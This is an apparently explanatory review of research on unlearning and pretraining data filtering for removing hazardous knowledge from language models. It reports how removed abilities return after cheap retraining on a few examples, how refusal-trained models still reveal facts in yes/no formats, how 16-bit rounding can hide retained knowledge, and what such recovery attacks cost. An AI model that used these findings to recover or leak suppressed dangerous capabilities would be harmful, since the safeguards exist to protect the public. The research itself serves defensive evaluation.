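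This was a single run, but RepNoise, a method that pushes activations on the target text towards random noise, was at least as abrupt. In all eight RepNoise runs, much of the remaining Perl ability disappeared in one step. Later checkpoints had also lost 0.20 to 0.25 in Bash, more than twice the limit.

Prediction loss was a poor indicator of these falls. When the loss on correct Perl answers had risen by about 0.25 nats, the model had lost 76% to 93% of its original success rate under RepNoise, but only 8% to 15% under NPO at a similar rise. A developer who monitored the loss without running the programs could badly misjudge the removal strength.

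Editing fewer layers made the decline gentler. With RMU confined to one layer, all five runs had a checkpoint at which the model had lost enough Perl while Python, Bash and general text stayed within their limits. With wider edits, at most two runs out of five did. But the Perl target was a loss of at least 56% of the original success rate, so a model that met it could still solve about 41% of the problems. The researchers also picked the layer and the checkpoints with hindsight. When they tried to choose a stopping point while all-layer runs were in progress, three of five damaged Bash too much before reaching the Perl target. With Bash added to the retain set, all five runs still damaged it too much.

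The five successful single-layer models then recovered at least half of their lost Perl ability after training on eight examples. For a model that had fallen from 94% to 41%, that means a return to about 68% or higher. Some of this recovery could come from knowledge of similar languages, which a model that had never learned Perl would also have. But eight examples are very few to learn a programming language from, so the models probably still had most of the ability before this training.

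Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding the weights or features that store a concept and editing only those. None clearly beat an ordinary edit. One resisted recovery better than RMU, but so did some edits to randomly chosen features, so the improvement may not have come from finding the right location.

### Test format and numerical precision

A model can retain a fact that it refuses to state. Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse a set of geography questions, and both refused all 159. They then used a much smaller model to generate possible answers and asked the trained copies whether each one was right, yes or no. When the true answer was among the possible answers, the copies picked it 90.8% of the time on average, compared with 96.2% for the original model.

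An attacker would have gained nothing in this case. Across all 159 questions, including those where the suggestions left out the true answer, the copies got 83.7% right, slightly less than the 85.2% the small model got alone. The result matters because the refusal test had made the knowledge seem completely inaccessible.

The same gap appeared with RMU. After the researchers edited a late layer, models ranked the true completion of a geographical statement first in only 47% to 60% of cases, but they identified every true answer in all eight runs when asked yes-or-no questions. All eight runs also exceeded the damage limits, so these models lost useful capability but retained the facts.

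Numerical precision can distort the results too. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release the weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds them. Near 0.0123, for example, 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that, or about 0.25% of the weight, disappears. In early Perl runs, the drop in the likelihood of correct answers was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the original 32-bit models. A developer who tested only the 32-bit version could therefore release a model that retained much more of the removed knowledge than the tests suggested.

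Rounding weights to 16 bits can also hide recovery. After the gentlest retraining, 82% of the regained Perl ability was missing in 16-bit tests (95% confidence interval 51% to 107%). After stronger retraining, almost all of it remained, so developers can't rely on rounding as a defence. They also can't estimate the effect of rounding by counting the rounded weights. In another experiment, rounding erased 37% to 41% of the intended changes, but the number of harmful requests the models complied with changed by no more than 8 out of 200.

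### The case that low damage makes removal last

Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning fails to last because it damages the model. If they are right, developers would not have to accept more damage to make removal more durable.

The researchers explain why unlearned facts can return using the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening that fact, but also by weakening the model's concept of a capital. By their measure, which compares the directions of the weight changes, unlearning the sentence weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the original. Later retraining on related text will probably involve the same general concepts, so it repairs them and makes the unlearned facts accessible again.

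Their main evidence comes from 50 unlearning runs on WMDP questions. In each, they recorded the model's accuracy when its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning past that point and then retrained the model. Retraining restored much of the accuracy lost after that point but none of the accuracy lost before it.

The 0.1% threshold is far stricter than the limits in the Perl experiments. If a model's loss is 2 nats, a 0.1% rise is 0.002 nats, and Proud and Fram allowed 0.05 nats, 25 times as much. Their single-layer models could have stayed within that limit and still been damaged enough for Sondej and Yang to expect a quick recovery, so the two sets of results are compatible. But Sondej and Yang found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it may differ for other models or methods.

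Their method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), tries to leave the general concepts alone. The training step for a table of weights is a product of two lists of numbers: the activations that enter it and the gradients that come back from the loss. CIR removes the common part of each list before multiplying them. For an activation $x$, it first removes the component along the average activation, whose direction is $\hat{m}$, and then the components along the $k$ directions $p_i$ in which activations vary most across the forget set:

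$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad x_{\text{pure}} = x' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(x'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Sondej and Yang used 24 such directions for activations and 36 for gradients. They assume that whatever many texts share is general knowledge and the rest is specific to the fact.

Suppose the activations for the Paris sentence are $(10, 1)$, where the first number represents capitals in general and the second represents Paris. The activations for the Madrid sentence are $(10, 0)$. An ordinary step is proportional to the Paris activations, so it changes the Paris score by $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$ units and the Madrid score by $10 \times 10 = 100$, damaging both facts almost equally. After CIR removes the first number, the step is proportional to $(0, 1)$ and changes the Paris score by 1 unit. CIR therefore needs more or larger steps to remove the Paris fact, but they don't change the Madrid score.

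Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology questions and 165 hacking questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed a 3% rise for two older methods, GradDiff and circuit breaking, because neither had lowered accuracy by more than a point within the 0.1% limit. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. After unlearning, Sondej and Yang retrained each model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

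The reduction in accuracy that survived retraining was about 80 times as large with CIR as with the best older method in biology, and 30 times as large in hacking. These ratios are so high because the older methods' lasting effect was close to zero. The paper's claim of 30 times less damage is simply the ratio of the two stopping limits. A version of CIR that did no training on retained text still left accuracy after retraining at 51% in biology and 41% in hacking, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The more informative result is that raising CIR's own limit from 0.1% to 1% added very little lasting removal.

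This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a small removal. Sondej and Yang expect that real safety would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and if the damage adds up with each fact, it could reach a 0.1% limit before enough facts are removed. They also measured damage only as an average. Their retraining tested whether the knowledge had survived, but not how hard it would be to teach the model the same facts again.

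Low damage can also mean that a removal was too narrow. In one of their examples of ordinary unlearning, forgetting the Paris sentence in English affected the German version 54% as strongly, the Russian version 16% and the Portuguese version 4%. Only tests in several languages and formats would show whether CIR has the same weakness. Removing knowledge of Perl would be another hard test, because much of what a program needs is common to many programs and CIR would not remove that shared knowledge. Proud and Fram did not try CIR.

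### Filtering and its errors

Data filtering avoids the problem of suppressed knowledge, because a model trained without the dangerous material is in effect its own reference model. How much damage filtering does depends on the filter's mistakes.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage of their filter flagged any document with at least two of 6,178 terms typical of hazardous biology papers. An optional second stage used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The first stage flagged 9.4% of the documents for the final phase of training, and the classifier restored almost half of them. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

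The table shows percentages of correct answers. In the third column, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

| Filter in main phase / final phase | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list / word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list / both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
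| Both stages / both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Filtering with the word list in the main phase and both stages in the final phase cut the share of hazardous answers the model knew from 24% to 12%, measured with answer options shown and corrected for guessing. It lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points. Using the word list alone lowered the score by 1.7 points and removed no more hazardous knowledge by the same measure. Each filter had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The apparent gain in general ability comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage.

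The multiple-choice scores exclude 405 WMDP questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full biology test. A model that knows no hazardous biology could therefore score far above the 25% expected from random guessing, which would make the removal look less effective than it was.

O'Brien and colleagues measured damage to harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's high school and college biology questions. They left out virology because it overlaps so much with WMDP. RMU damaged virology more than any other subject, so these scores can't show whether filtering spares it.

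The word list probably discarded a good deal of harmless text. In a test collection where about a third of the documents contained the targeted knowledge, it flagged 98% of those documents, but only 44% of all the documents it flagged contained that knowledge. Ordinary web text contains much less hazardous biology, so the share of flagged documents that are harmless is probably higher there.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that better classifier scores don't guarantee a better model. They rated classifiers by F1, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. But when they trained language models on the filtered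 data, adding Claude as a second stage slightly raised the score on hazardous questions compared with no filtering. They suspect that the documents in the classifier test, which were written by AI, were too unlike real training data.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and accuracy did not drop significantly on any harmless test. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which it had beaten guessing. This means the model knew only about 12% of the answers without filtering and still knew about 8% with it. Stricter settings mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology. Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with a fixed set of capabilities.

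### What it costs to undo filtering

Chen and colleagues left durability to future work, but O'Brien and colleagues tested it by retraining their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it soon defeated circuit breaking. In the relearning tests on gradient masking, RMU also failed about seven times sooner than strict filtering.

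Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material supplied in its prompt. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood every combination of attacks. This weakness matters more for models that can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search without the model.

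The need for ten thousand steps also gives less protection than it may seem, because the steps are cheap to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for one such attack would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that extra steps are cheap. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training text, which would take perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. If so, the protection depends mostly on how hard the missing material is to find.

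Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, measured what it takes to restore the lost capability when the missing data is mostly public. They trained protein language models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral proteins in the training data and some without. These models learn from sequences of amino acids as other language models learn from text, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations.

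The damage fell almost entirely on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats and changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.006, a collateral damage ratio of no more than 0.04. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia topics had a ratio of about 0.5 on unrelated subjects. The two cases are very different, though, and viral proteins may be easier to separate from other proteins.

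Larger models lost more capability to filtering. Going from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of viral mutations by 0.196 on a correlation scale without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models improved equally. The loss also varied by virus family: in the largest model, six sets of retrovirus measurements accounted for more than half of the total drop across 31 viral sets, while some other families showed almost no drop. An average can therefore overstate the benefit of removal or hide the damage.

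Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the computing cost $47 to $79. At the same prices, it would cost about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters and under 20 cents for the two smallest. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, retraining a model 100 times larger than the largest would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which a determined group could afford. That is a guess from a few models of one type, each trained once. Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models needed more data to recover, contrary to what Rathi and Radford had found in language models.

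Even training on permitted data restored some of the ability. The largest filtered model's score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214 after training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved and still scored 0.091 higher. None of these scores measures the ability to cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links such scores to that ability for models of this kind.

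### Counting the benefit that remains

A fair comparison would use the removal strength that remains after an attack instead of the strength at release. Let $R(B)$ be the removal strength after the most successful recovery attempt costing no more than $B$. It should be measured with the test format that reveals the most knowledge and at the numerical precision people will use. $R(0)$ then covers people who only type questions, and $R(\$100)$ covers someone who rents a computer for a day. The budget should include data, expertise and computing, each listed separately because an attacker may already have the data.

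How much each value should count depends on who the developer is worried about. Suppose two methods do the same damage to virology. Method A removes 80% of the dangerous knowledge, but only 10% stays removed after cheap retraining. Method B removes 50%, and 40% stays removed. If a share $s$ of potential attackers would retrain the model, the average removal they face is

$$80 - 70s \text{ for A} \quad\text{and}\quad 50 - 10s \text{ for B}.$$

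A is better if fewer than half of the attackers would retrain the model, and B is better if more would. A company that keeps its weights private can reasonably assume that $s$ is small unless someone steals the weights. With an open-weight model, the few attackers who could make a weapon are probably also those most able to retrain the model, so $R(B)$ at a realistic budget should count for much more than $R(0)$.

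Damage should be measured as the released model's loss in each protected domain, including any loss from added defences such as circuit breaking. Dividing benefit by damage is risky when the damage is close to zero. A method that removes 1% of the dangerous knowledge and lowers the virology score by 0.01 points has a better ratio than one that removes 60% and lowers the score by 1 point, but it provides almost no protection. Developers should publish both the benefit and the damage. Any of the decision rules from radiotherapy can then use $R(B)$ in place of the removal strength at release.

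The benefit also depends on what else attackers can get. If another open-weight model of similar ability still has the knowledge, removing it from this one protects very little, even if the removal lasts, and users lose just as much virology knowledge. The benefit can therefore shrink after release even if nobody attacks the model. A developer who justified the damage by a lack of alternatives would need to check again whenever a comparable model appeared.
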